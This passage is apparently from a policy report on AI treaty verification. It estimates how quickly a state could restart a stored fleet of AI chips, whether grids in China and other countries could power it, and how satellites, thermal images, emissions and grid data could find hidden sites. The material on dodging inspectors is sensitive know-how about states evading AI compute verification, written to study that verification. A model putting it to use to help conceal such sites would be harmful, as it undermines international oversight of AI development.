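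In March 2024, Core Scientific agreed to host CoreWeave's GPUs at an existing data center it had just taken over in Austin, Texas. By June 3 it had delivered 16 MW, more than 30 days early. The job took at most about three months, compared with seven months for the first 8 MW at Denton.

Installation time would grow more slowly than fleet size, because more crews can work at once. At Colossus, xAI installed an average of 820 GPUs a day while also preparing the building. At that rate, crews could put about 25,000 GPUs back into an emptied hall in a month. If the owner had stored GB200s as complete racks, 100,000 GPUs would fill 1,389 racks, and crews installing 30 racks a day would finish in 46 days. Testing would add a few weeks, though the first groups of racks could start training while crews installed the rest.

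Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2, Abilene and Denton campuses together have about 2,030 MW of IT power. The three could run 1.4 million H100s if they held no other chips.

This speed depends on what happens to the halls in the meantime. The utility may give the unused megawatts to another customer, or the owner may rent the space for ordinary cloud computing. Cooling pipes can corrode if nobody maintains them. An agreement could also require owners to remove the transformers, switchgear or cooling pumps along with the chips. Large transformers are slow to replace, so a rule requiring the removal of a few large pieces of equipment could delay the site more than one covering thousands of chips. A state that had secretly stored spares would still avoid most of that delay.

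### Reliability that a hurried state could give up

The dates in company records show when a customer accepted the site, and commercial customers demand a lot. IREN expected its AI contracts to reach more than $4 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, then moved the target to January 2027, possibly the end of February. IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) links the delay to a network upgrade that the customer requested at the Texas site. Kollmann, in *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*, quotes the company's co-chief executive also blaming suppliers' timing. A state that was its own customer could have started without the upgrade.

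Such a state could also omit the backup generators and the second set of distribution equipment, shorten the tests, and finish the building only roughly. Each measure might save one or two months, and together they might save roughly three to six. The saving could be larger if the generators would have been the last equipment to arrive.

The cost would be more interruptions. If the site loses h hours of training each week, the run lasts

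planned days ÷ (1 − h/168)

because a week has 168 hours. Suppose the power fails once a week at a converted mine. The site is dark for two hours, engineers need three hours to restart the cluster and replace broken parts, and the GPUs spend another hour repeating work since the last saved copy. The 146-day run on 100,000 H100s would then take 151 days. With three failures a week and 12 hours lost each time, it would take 186 days, or 40 days longer than planned.

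Either loss is smaller than the three months saved. By starting three months early, the state could lose up to 38 percent of its training hours and still finish no later than if it had waited for commercial-standard power. Repeated sudden outages would also break some power supplies and memory modules, which the state could replace from servers still in storage.

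## National electricity statistics: China's surplus and what other states could spare

A converted mine or an empty AI hall already has a power connection, but power stations elsewhere still have to generate the electricity. A fleet that draws a few hundred megawatts would add little to a large country's demand. For a fleet that draws several gigawatts, or for one in a small country, the whole grid's spare capacity matters. China is the most discussed case because it has the world's largest electricity system and far fewer AI chips than the United States.

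### China and the United States in figures

The figures with an asterisk are rough estimates.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 3,890 GW at the end of 2025; 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026 | About 1,300 GW* |
| Additions | 550 GW in 2025; about 270 GW net in January–October 2026 | About 50 GW in 2025* |
| Generation in 2025 | 10,580 TWh | 4,430 TWh |
| Record peak demand | 1,557 GW, August 2026 | About 760 GW* |
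| Hours run by coal plants | 4,147 in 2025 (all fuel-burning plants); 1,998 in the first half of 2026 | About 4,200 in 2025* |
| Curtailed wind and solar | 360 TWh in the first half of 2026* | 10–20 TWh a year* |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours. Curtailed electricity is electricity that wind and solar plants could have produced but didn't, because there was no demand for it or no line to carry it.

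China's 2025 figures come from Lianhe Ratings' *2026 年电力行业分析* (2026), which draws on data from the China Electricity Council (CEC), the industry's association. The October total for installed capacity comes from WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), and the record peak load comes from Xinhua's *全国用电负荷入夏以来第四次创历史新高* (2026). Qin and Shearer's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026) gives the 2026 coal and curtailment figures. The American generation figure is from the EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026).

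The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) put 2025 generation at 9,716 TWh, which is less than the 10,370 TWh the country consumed. The bureau leaves out some small producers, especially of solar power (The Standard, *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years*, 2026). Subtracting consumption from the bureau's total would therefore give a shortage that doesn't exist.

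Coal plants in both countries run a little under half the time, but China's coal fleet is about seven times as large and still growing. According to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*, China and India together accounted for nearly all the world's new coal capacity that year, with China adding 78 GW. China's coal plants nevertheless generated 1.2 percent less electricity in 2025.

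Construction has slowed in 2026. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) reports that the CEC expected about 4,300 GW of capacity by the end of the year. To reach that, China would have to add 140 GW in November and December, after averaging 27 GW a month until then. Chinese developers often finish projects in December, but this would be a very large year-end rush.

### Why nameplate capacity overstates the surplus

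China's nameplate capacity, the most its power stations can produce in good conditions, is 2.7 times its record peak demand. China cannot count on having all of the 2,600 GW difference to spare, because nearly half of its capacity is wind and solar plants, which often produce little or nothing.

According to the Lianhe Ratings report, an average Chinese solar plant produced as much electricity in 2025 as it would have in 1,088 hours at full power, or 12 percent of the year. The equivalent figures were 1,979 hours for wind and 7,809 for nuclear. A gigawatt of solar therefore produced about a seventh as much electricity as a gigawatt of nuclear. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but 22 percent of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

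The time of day matters as well as the total. Exame's *Calor e crescimento industrial levam demanda de energia da China* (2026) reports that renewables supplied over 600 GW, more than 40 percent of national demand, at a record peak in July. A few hours later, the solar power was gone while air conditioners were still running. An official of the National Energy Administration (NEA) named "extreme heat without wind" and "evening peaks without sun" as causes of local shortages (Liu (2026), in *今年迎峰度夏全国用电负荷三创历史新高*).

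Chinese planners count effective capacity, meaning capacity that can be relied on at peak demand. The CEC forecasts over 400 GW of new plants in 2026, of which about 100 GW would be effective, roughly equal to the growth in peak demand (Liao (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). The NEA counted a similar share in the year to June 2026, when 110 GW of about 400 GW came from sources such as coal, gas and hydroelectric plants that operators can turn up when needed (Wang (2026), in *国家能源局：全国用电负荷三创历史新高*). About three quarters of China's new capacity therefore does little to meet peak demand, and rising demand takes up most of the rest.

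### Spare power on a hot evening and on an average day

The next table estimates what China's power stations could supply on a hot, still evening. The shares of capacity available are assumptions that allow for breakdowns, maintenance, low rivers and limited gas.

| Source | Installed | Share available | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,263 GW | 85% | 1,074 GW |
| Gas and other fuels | about 300 GW | 65% | 195 GW |
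| Hydroelectric | about 450 GW | 65% | 293 GW |
| Nuclear | about 63 GW | 90% | 57 GW |
| Wind | about 700 GW | 5% | 35 GW |
| Solar | about 1,300 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Total | about 4,080 GW | | 1,654 GW |

That is about 100 GW, or 6 percent, above the record peak. The result depends heavily on coal. If 90 percent of the coal plants were available instead of 85 percent, the spare capacity would rise to 160 GW. Batteries can also supply part of the evening peak for a few hours, and China added around 74 GW of new energy storage in 2025, according to Global Energy Monitor. But grid operators have to hold back some plants in case others fail.

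Other evidence points to a similar or somewhat larger figure. ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%* reports an official 2030 target of 10 percent more supply than demand at the highest peak, which today would be about 156 GW. Because this is still a target, the government presumably can't yet count on that margin everywhere. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, is more optimistic. He said in Global Times' *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity* (2026) that coal plants had some 20 percent redundant capacity in summer, or about 250 GW. An estimate of 100 to 250 GW for the national surplus at peak seems reasonable.

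On an average day, far more capacity is free. China's coal plants ran for 1,998 of the 4,344 hours in the first half of 2026, or 46 percent of the time, so they produced about 580 GW on average. If 85 percent of their capacity could run, another 490 GW was available. Maritime Professional's *China's Appetite for Coal Wanes* gives a similar figure from Wood Mackenzie of 48.2 percent for 2025, down from as much as 60 percent in 2011.

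China's electricity demand varies more by season than by time of day. On January 19, 2026, during a cold spell, China used 30.5 TWh, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：冬季用電負荷首超14億千瓦，單日用電量首破300億千瓦時* (2026). Demand averaged 1,270 GW that day, only 8 percent below the peak, so waiting until night would have freed little power. In October, average demand was about 1,170 GW, nearly 400 GW below the August record.

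Curtailed wind and solar power is less useful for a stored fleet than the total suggests. Qin and Shearer estimate 360 TWh for half a year, which would average 83 GW, but this includes their estimate of unreported curtailment, so official totals would be lower. They acknowledge that not all of it could have replaced coal at the same time and place. The power also comes in bursts at midday and in windy weeks, so a training run that relied on it would keep stopping. The idle coal plants are a better match because they can run day and night.

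### China's accelerators against its grid

Epoch AI, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million accelerators to China. If China stored all of them and later switched them on, they would draw 2.2 GW, at about 2 kilowatts each with cooling. Epoch AI often gives such totals in H100-equivalents rather than chips. If it did so here, and the whole fleet were Huawei's less efficient Ascend 910Cs, the fleet would draw 2.6 to 3.5 GW by the earlier estimates. China could also have more chips than this, because its factories keep producing them and the count may omit some smuggled ones.

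China had 4,130 GW of generating capacity at the end of September, according to ITHome's *国家能源局：截至 9 月底全国累计发电装机容量 41.3 亿千瓦，同比增长 11.2%*. A month later it had 4,160 GW. The fleet's 2.2 GW is about a fourteenth of the 30 GW net increase, but both totals are rounded, so the true increase could be anywhere from 20 to 40 GW. Effective capacity is the fairer comparison, and at 100 GW a year, China adds 2.2 GW of it about every eight days.

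The same fleet would use 1 to 2 percent of the estimated spare capacity on the worst evening, and less than half a percent of the idle coal capacity on an average day. Fuel wouldn't be a problem either. Coal plants would burn roughly 21,000 tonnes a day to supply 2.2 GW, and China mined about 13 million tonnes a day in 2025. Only a much larger fleet would strain national generation. Ten million accelerators would need about 20 GW, or up to a fifth of the spare capacity at peak.

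China's data services used 89.2 TWh from January to October 2026, 40.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). The increase averages 3.5 GW over those months, which is more than China's entire known stock of accelerators would draw. Those accelerators are presumably running now, so China has already supplied them with power.

### The dispute over power as China's advantage

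Many people in the American AI industry think electricity gives China an edge. In October 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of an "electron gap", noting that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW. A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, and cited its cheap electricity. David Fishman, an analyst of the Chinese power sector, told Fortune that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent.

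The argument usually includes the claim that China's accelerators need more electricity for the same computing, but that China can make up for this by using more chips and more electricity if electricity is plentiful and cheap. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used Nvidia's.

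In 2024 IFP, an American policy institute, called power the main technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the United States, and blamed ten-year delays in approving new lines and connecting generators. It expected American companies to go abroad or build their own gas plants. Many have since built their own plants, as the permits in Texas and the turbines at Southaven show.

Others argue that China is short of chips, not electricity. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The totals support him. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) notes that China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, yet China has under 6 percent of the accelerators that Epoch AI counted. If electricity were the main constraint, China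 should have a much larger share.

China's idle data centers are further evidence that power alone isn't enough to make a data center useful. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Investors had rushed to build AI centers, often where power was cheap, without the customers, networks or chips to make them useful. The figure is unofficial and may have changed since. But an idle AI center with a live power connection is a nearly ideal place to install a stored fleet of chips.

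Distance also counts against China's supposed advantage. Estimated curtailment over twelve months was 15 to 30 percent in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, but less than 3 percent in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui, which have far more people and companies. Eastern grids can have little power to spare. In Shanghai, demand peaked at 42.2 GW in 2025, local generation at 23.7 GW and imports at 22.0 GW, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026). Even if generation and imports had both peaked when demand did, the city would have had only 3.5 GW to spare, and a 2.2 GW fleet would take most of that.

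The government has responded by moving computing to where the power is. Its "East Data, West Compute" policy set up computing hubs across the country, with those in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia meant for work that can tolerate short delays in data transfer. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a 2023 order to put 60 percent of new computing capacity in the hubs and shift model training west. Strider and SCSP infer from the order's stricter tone that builders had not fully followed the earlier plan. Companies prefer to be near their customers and staff, and eastern cities also offered subsidies.

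A state that wants only to train a model can ignore most of those reasons. Signals take about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber, a delay that may bother users but doesn't slow a training run contained in one site. The west also has coal power for nights with little wind. The five exporting provinces alone brought about 57 GW of new coal plants into service between 2022 and mid-2026, about 26 times what the fleet needs.

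China seems to have enough data halls in its west and east, counting those only announced. Strider and SCSP found 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, 106 of them operating and 101 announced. The 184 with known figures had a combined capacity of over 750 quintillion operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, the sites could hold about 760,000 H100s or perhaps a million Ascend 910Cs, close to the size of the known fleet. However, builders do not finish every site they announce, and about half of these were still plans in early 2025.

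The two sides disagree less about a stored fleet than they appear to. Those who say chips are China's limit are talking about how many more it can make or buy, but a stored fleet already exists. Plentiful power can't add chips to that fleet, but it does let China run the inefficient ones it has. The extra electricity wouldn't cost much either. An Ascend fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents might need 100 MW more than 100,000 H100s would. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $53 million a year, about 2 percent of the price of the H100s. Power subsidies therefore hardly matter to a government trying to bring the fleet into use quickly, though they do matter to companies competing on price.

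The national reserve margin of 80 percent or more that Fishman described is plausible only if it counts plants that are unavailable on a windless evening. By the estimate above, the dependable margin is nearer 6 percent. That is ample for 2 or 3 GW, but it wouldn't support the unlimited expansion that some "electron gap" arguments imply.

### How fast China connects a large load

China has no public record like ERCOT's of loads waiting to connect to the grid, so estimates must rely on less direct evidence. Rules adopted in 2020 gave Chinese utilities about 22 to 32 working days for their own paperwork on a high-voltage connection, but these limits exclude construction, which takes most of the time.

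Long lines are a better measure. China began building the 800,000-volt line from northern Shaanxi to Anhui in March 2024, and the NEA listed it as newly in service in July 2026, so nearly 1,100 kilometers took at most 28 months. Oncor plans to spend 30 months building its Texas line of about 290 kilometers. The Chinese line carries direct current, which needs different equipment at its ends, but both lines need towers and wires, and the Chinese crews built about four times as many kilometers per month as Oncor plans to.

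A training site usually needs a substation and a short line. Chinese factories make a large share of the world's transformers, and state companies own nearly all of the grid, so the government would need to deal with few outsiders to get a site connected. If the data halls are already built, a new connection of a few hundred megawatts would probably take six to twelve months, or perhaps one to three months at a site with spare substation capacity. These durations are judgments, not recorded connection times. They place China in the "months" band for most of a large fleet, and in the "weeks" band for the part that fits into sites that already have power.

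China's power shortages in 2021 show the risk of relying only on capacity figures. High coal prices were the main cause, and blackouts and factory shutdowns spread across much of the country, according to Changemakr's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste* (2026). Coal plants stood idle because their owners lost money on every unit of electricity they sold. A government could order plants to run at a loss, and China's plants now hold over 30 days of coal. But a similar shortage during a breakout would force the government to choose between its training run and its factories.

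### Ordering industry to stop

Any government can free up electricity by making other users stop. Aluminum smelters are the simplest example. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws

500,000 × 14 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 800 MW

This is enough for 390,000 to 460,000 H100s with cooling. China makes about 45 million tonnes a year, which takes roughly 70 GW. To power its known accelerators, it would have to stop about 3 percent of this production.

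The cost would be modest for a government. Over a 146-day run, the smelter would lose 200,000 tonnes of aluminum output, worth $600 million at an assumed $3,000 a tonne. It would save the cost of raw materials, so the net loss would be smaller. The 400,000 H100s that used its power would have cost about $10 billion. But restarting a smelter is slow and expensive, so a government might prefer factories that can stop for a few hours without damage, such as cement mills and steelworks that melt scrap.

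Governments have given such orders many times. Sichuan, a province that depends on hydropower, told factories in most of its cities to close for about ten days during a drought in August 2022. Neighboring Yunnan made its aluminum smelters cut production in 2022 and 2023 when its reservoirs ran low. In the United States, the federal agency that sells power from dams in the Pacific Northwest paid smelters to shut down during the Western electricity crisis of 2001. In 2026, some governments responded to the Middle East crisis with emergency measures to save electricity, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

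At the end of July 2026, Wang quoted the NEA as saying that no region had asked users to cut back or rationed power that summer, so China still had these measures in reserve. *China's power load hits record high, may top 1.6 billion kilowatts* (Mo and Li, 2026) puts the country's capacity for managing peak demand at more than 90 GW, about 40 times what the fleet would need. Reducing air conditioning is another option. Cooling accounts for about 30 percent of summer demand, so cutting it by 1 percent would free over 4 GW at the peak.

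A state can free up electricity by ordering industry to use less, but a data center still needs a grid connection large enough to receive it. If a smelter in Inner Mongolia stops, its 800 MW becomes available at its own substation and, within limits, to the surrounding grid. A data center 500 kilometers away with a 50 MW line can still draw only 50 MW. The state has to put its chips near the factory it closes, or choose a site that already has a strong connection and close factories elsewhere on the same grid.

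A state may not need to close its factories for long. If supply is too tight for 100 hours during the run, the factories have to stop only for those hours, or the data center could pause instead. Losing 100 of 3,504 hours would lengthen a 146-day run by about four days, plus some time for restarts. Dependable capacity at the peak matters much less to a state that will accept such interruptions.

### The United States, the Gulf and smaller states

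The next table compares several countries' average electricity demand with that of a 200 MW site, about enough to run 100,000 H100s. The figures for countries other than China and the United States are rough, and those for the United Arab Emirates are from before the recent war.

| Country | Average demand | 200 MW as a share | Power used by aluminum smelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,180 GW | 0.02% | About 70 GW |
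| United States | About 500 GW | 0.04% | About 1 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | About 20 GW | 1% | About 4 GW |
| North Korea | About 3 GW | 7% | Very little |
| Iceland | About 2.2 GW | 9% | About 1.4 GW |

The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China but has a far larger potential fleet, since American companies own most of the accelerators that Epoch AI traced. Ten million of them at 2 kilowatts each would draw 20 GW, or 4 percent of average American demand, while China's known fleet would draw about 0.2 percent of Chinese demand. By this measure, an American breakout would strain the national electricity supply more than a Chinese one would.

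But the United States supplies those chips with power today, and would lack that power later only if other users took it over during the agreement. Its difficulties would be regional, because the links between its three main grids are weak and spare power in the West can't do much for Virginia. It has few smelters left to close, so it would have to take power from cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centers and other industries. It could also order old power stations to stay open, as the Energy Department has repeatedly done with coal plants since 2025 under emergency powers.

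A Gulf exporter such as the United Arab Emirates has less power to spare, but that power is unusually convenient to use. Demand in the Emirates falls by about half from summer to winter, mainly because people use less air conditioning. Many gas plants are idle in winter, and a 146-day run that began in early November would end in late March, before the worst heat. The main aluminum company has several gigawatts of its own generating capacity, so the government could redirect a large, steady supply by dealing with one company that it partly owns. The gas supply may be less secure than the power plants. The Emirates have long imported some of their gas by pipeline from Qatar, and the war showed how quickly fighting can interrupt trade in the region.

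The effect of a 200 MW site on a small state depends on what else uses the power. Iceland could free enough by closing the smallest of its three smelters, which draws over 300 MW. North Korea has no comparable industrial load to redirect. The site would take 7 percent of its supply, and the government would have to cut off homes and factories that are already short of power. Training would also disturb a grid this small. By the earlier formula, the 40 MW drop in demand when 100,000 H100s pause would change the frequency of a 3 GW grid by about 0.1 hertz per second, about 20 times as fast as on a 60 GW grid. The engineers would need filler calculations or batteries from the first day.

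A state can have a large grid and still run short of power. Iran has roughly twice the Emirates' generating capacity, but in the summers of 2024 and 2025 it fell well over 10 GW short of peak demand, and the government closed offices and cut power to factories. A chip site drawing 200 MW would barely worsen that shortage, but one drawing a gigawatt or two would lengthen the blackouts unless the state ran it mainly in spring and autumn or gave it its own generators, which sanctions make harder to buy.

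## Satellite images, emissions and grid data: can the power source be found?

A state can run its chip site on dedicated generators instead of the grid, but the generators stand outdoors, where other states may see them. An inspector, whether from a treaty body or a foreign intelligence agency, has to find a large undeclared electrical load, then show that AI chips are drawing the power, and do both early enough for other states to respond.

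The next table lists the physical signs. The host state is the one where the suspected site lies.

| Sign | Usual sensor | Resolution | Host state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | Free Sentinel-2 satellite images | 10 m | Not needed |
| Cooling units, turbines and substations | Commercial optical satellites | 30–50 cm | Not needed |
| The same equipment seen from the side | Aircraft and drones | A few centimeters | Needed for access to the airspace |
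| Heat from running equipment | Thermal satellites | 3.5 m (HotSat-2) to 100 m (Landsat) | Not needed |
| Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel | The Sentinel-5P satellite | About 3.5 by 5.5 km | Not needed |
| Fuel trucks, tanks and pipeline trenches | Optical satellites | 50 cm to 10 m | Needed for delivery records |
| A steady new load on the grid | Utility meters | One customer | Needed, except through spying |
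| Sound and vibration | Sensors near the site | One site | Usually needed |

### Cooling equipment, substations and lines

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. A warehouse of the same size has loading bays and trucks instead.

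The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that images with 50-centimeter pixels show most of this equipment. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. A recent image that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, so private analysts order them mainly for places they already suspect.

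Substations in the United States usually stand in the open on a gray concrete lot, but in China and the United Arab Emirates they are often covered by a building. Where the equipment is visible, its size gives a rough idea of how much power the site could draw. At xAI's Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that a new substation could carry about 150 MW because it was about as big as another that the utility had rated at 150 MW. The utility's plans matched this estimate. But a substation may also supply other customers nearby, and its size doesn't show how much power is flowing.

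Dated satellite images are especially good for checking construction. Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. An inspector could check a government's declared schedule in the same way.

Turbines are also visible in satellite images, with their exhaust stacks and air filters in rows. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 show 35 turbines at Colossus 1. The Federation of American Scientists counts 12 in a satellite image from October 2025, within the 15 that the county permit allows.

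### Counting fans to estimate power

Epoch AI has turned pictures of cooling equipment into estimates of megawatts. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of the unit. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical relationship fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is arithmetic:

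IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the units must also remove. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE then gives facility power, as before.

A Google building in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The permit confirms the size of the towers but not the power in use. Epoch AI's separate entry for the Omaha site puts each of two buildings at only 79 MW of IT power, so the towers presumably have spare capacity or serve more than one building.

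Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80 percent of cases. For an estimate of 150 MW, the true value would usually be between 107 and 210 MW. The 60 MW between the estimate and the upper figure could run about 41,000 H100s, so the method can find a large site but is too imprecise to verify how many chips it runs. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same cases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs.

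It did much worse on Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat than dry equipment of the same size, so the estimate was much too high. They noticed the error because the result was implausible, but they might have missed an error of 50 percent.

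Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building at Abilene, which gave figures between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Some of the figures came from company statements or permits. A state breaking an agreement wouldn't publish either, so estimates of its sites would probably be less accurate, unless intelligence agencies had better sources of their own.

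Satellite images can still expose an exaggerated claim. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported a satellite-based estimate of 350 MW of cooling at a site that had supposedly reached 1 GW. The turbines there that month had a rated capacity of 495 to 566 MW. Cooling and turbine capacity both limit how much power the chips could use, and the cooling limit was lower. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* later estimated 946 MW, using drone images and company statements as well as satellite images.

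Even a perfect estimate of power would leave the amount of computing uncertain. By the earlier figures, 100 MW of IT power could run A100s equivalent to 34,000 H100s, or Rubin GPUs equivalent to 246,000. That sevenfold range is much wider than the usual error in power estimates. An inspector with records of which chips the state owned could narrow it.

### What 45 percent coverage means

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. A year earlier the figure was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Some of this growth presumably came from adding sites to the database and some from new chips at sites already in it.

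The 45 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a hidden site would be discovered. Epoch AI starts from announcements, news and other databases, works mostly on the United States, and prioritizes large sites. It hasn't tried to search every country, so many of the missing sites may be easy to find. But most of the sites it did find belong to companies that had no reason to hide them.

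Satellite images are also far more useful when a tip narrows the search to one county. When Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts soon picked out the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without a lead, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Inspectors would therefore want informants and purchase records along with their images.

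Some data centers also have no obvious external cooling fans, which are the main clue. Amazon's standard design is one example, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as racks draw more power.

### Heat in infrared images

Thermal images can show whether the equipment visible in optical images is running. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. It works at night, but clouds can block its view.

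The available satellites differ mainly in resolution. The American government's Landsat 8 has thermal pixels 100 meters across, while those of HotSat-2, operated by the British company SatVu, are 3.5 meters across (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026). A data hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover 2,000 square meters, a fifth of one Landsat pixel, so the surrounding ground would dilute its heat. The same hall would fill about 160 HotSat-2 pixels, enough to distinguish the cooling units from the roof.

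SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite went into orbit on March 30, 2026 and became operational on June 29, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) had released a thermal image, at 3.5-meter resolution, of a large Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* quotes the company as saying the image revealed which substations and cooling systems were under load. SatVu's previous satellite worked for only six months in 2023, so the image was presumably about two years old when released.

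SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* also advertises thermal images as a way to tell when a data center goes live. That would help detect a stored fleet being brought into use, because a state might put its chips into a hall that already had all its outdoor equipment. But the claim comes from the company that sells the images, so it is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's comparisons with known sites. SatVu plans eight satellites, but until more are in orbit, one satellite has to serve customers all over the world and can't watch many suspected sites closely.

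Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature changes little over the day, because the chips run around the clock. A warehouse roof, by contrast, heats up in the sun and cools at night. But a Bitcoin mine also runs day and night, and the Rockdale image shows that its heat is just as visible.

### Turbine exhaust and fuel deliveries

At the 34 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a data center powered by onsite gas turbines releases almost three times as much heat at its site as one that takes its power from the grid. A plant that supplies 200 MW burns fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Roughly 390 MW leaves as waste heat, mostly through the exhaust stacks, and the data center gives off the other 200 MW. At Southaven, a thermal camera on an aircraft showed individual turbines running.

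Turbines and engines also produce nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs some sunlight. The European satellite Sentinel-5P measures this absorption once a day, in the early afternoon. Its pixels are several kilometers across, so it can indicate that something in an area is burning fuel but can't identify which building.

By averaging many months of Sentinel-5P data, researchers can identify individual sources that emit about 100 to 400 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, though this range is a rough estimate.

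- Diesel engines without pollution controls would emit more than 1,000 kilograms an hour to supply 200 MW, which should stand out.
- Modern gas turbines would emit about 80 kilograms, just under the limit.
- Gas turbines with catalytic controls, which American regulators often require, would emit less than 10 kilograms.

Nitrogen dioxide is thus a good sign of a large diesel plant away from cities but a poor sign of a gas plant. The need to average measurements over months also makes detection harder, because a run on the full fleet lasts only about five months.

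Fuel deliveries are easier to see when they come by road than by pipeline. The 200 MW site would need 58 tankers of liquefied gas a day, and if each spent an hour there, an image taken at a random moment would show two or three. Unlike at a refinery, a row of tankers beside a data center is unusual. Gas pipelines are visible mainly during construction, when the trench leaves a long strip of bare ground. After that, only the operator's records show how much gas is flowing, and inspectors would need the host state to share them.

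### Unexplained load in grid data

Data from a utility's meters would answer many questions that satellite images can't. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes looking for unauthorized data centers by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. It also suggests using a site's energy consumption to estimate how much computation it has done.

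Like an estimate from satellite images, this one needs the chip type as well.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a site in a large country. A 200 MW site would add 0.02 percent to China's demand, far less than a change in the weather. In Iceland it would add 9 percent, and anybody comparing the country's power output with its known industries would notice the difference. For most states, inspectors would need readings from individual substations or customers, which the host state controls.

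A steady load is also common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many in China and many owned by companies in other businesses. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock as well. A list of loads above 10 MW would therefore give inspectors places to visit but wouldn't identify the one with AI chips.

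A state's declared sites are easier to check when it cooperates. Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting, in which inspectors compare a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use. An unexplained excess could mean the site has undeclared chips. The comparison works best at a site with one type of chip.

Utility records don't cover plants that supply a data center without using the grid. Satellites detect those plants better than they detect grid power, so the two methods partly fill each other's gaps.

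### How small a site can inspectors find?

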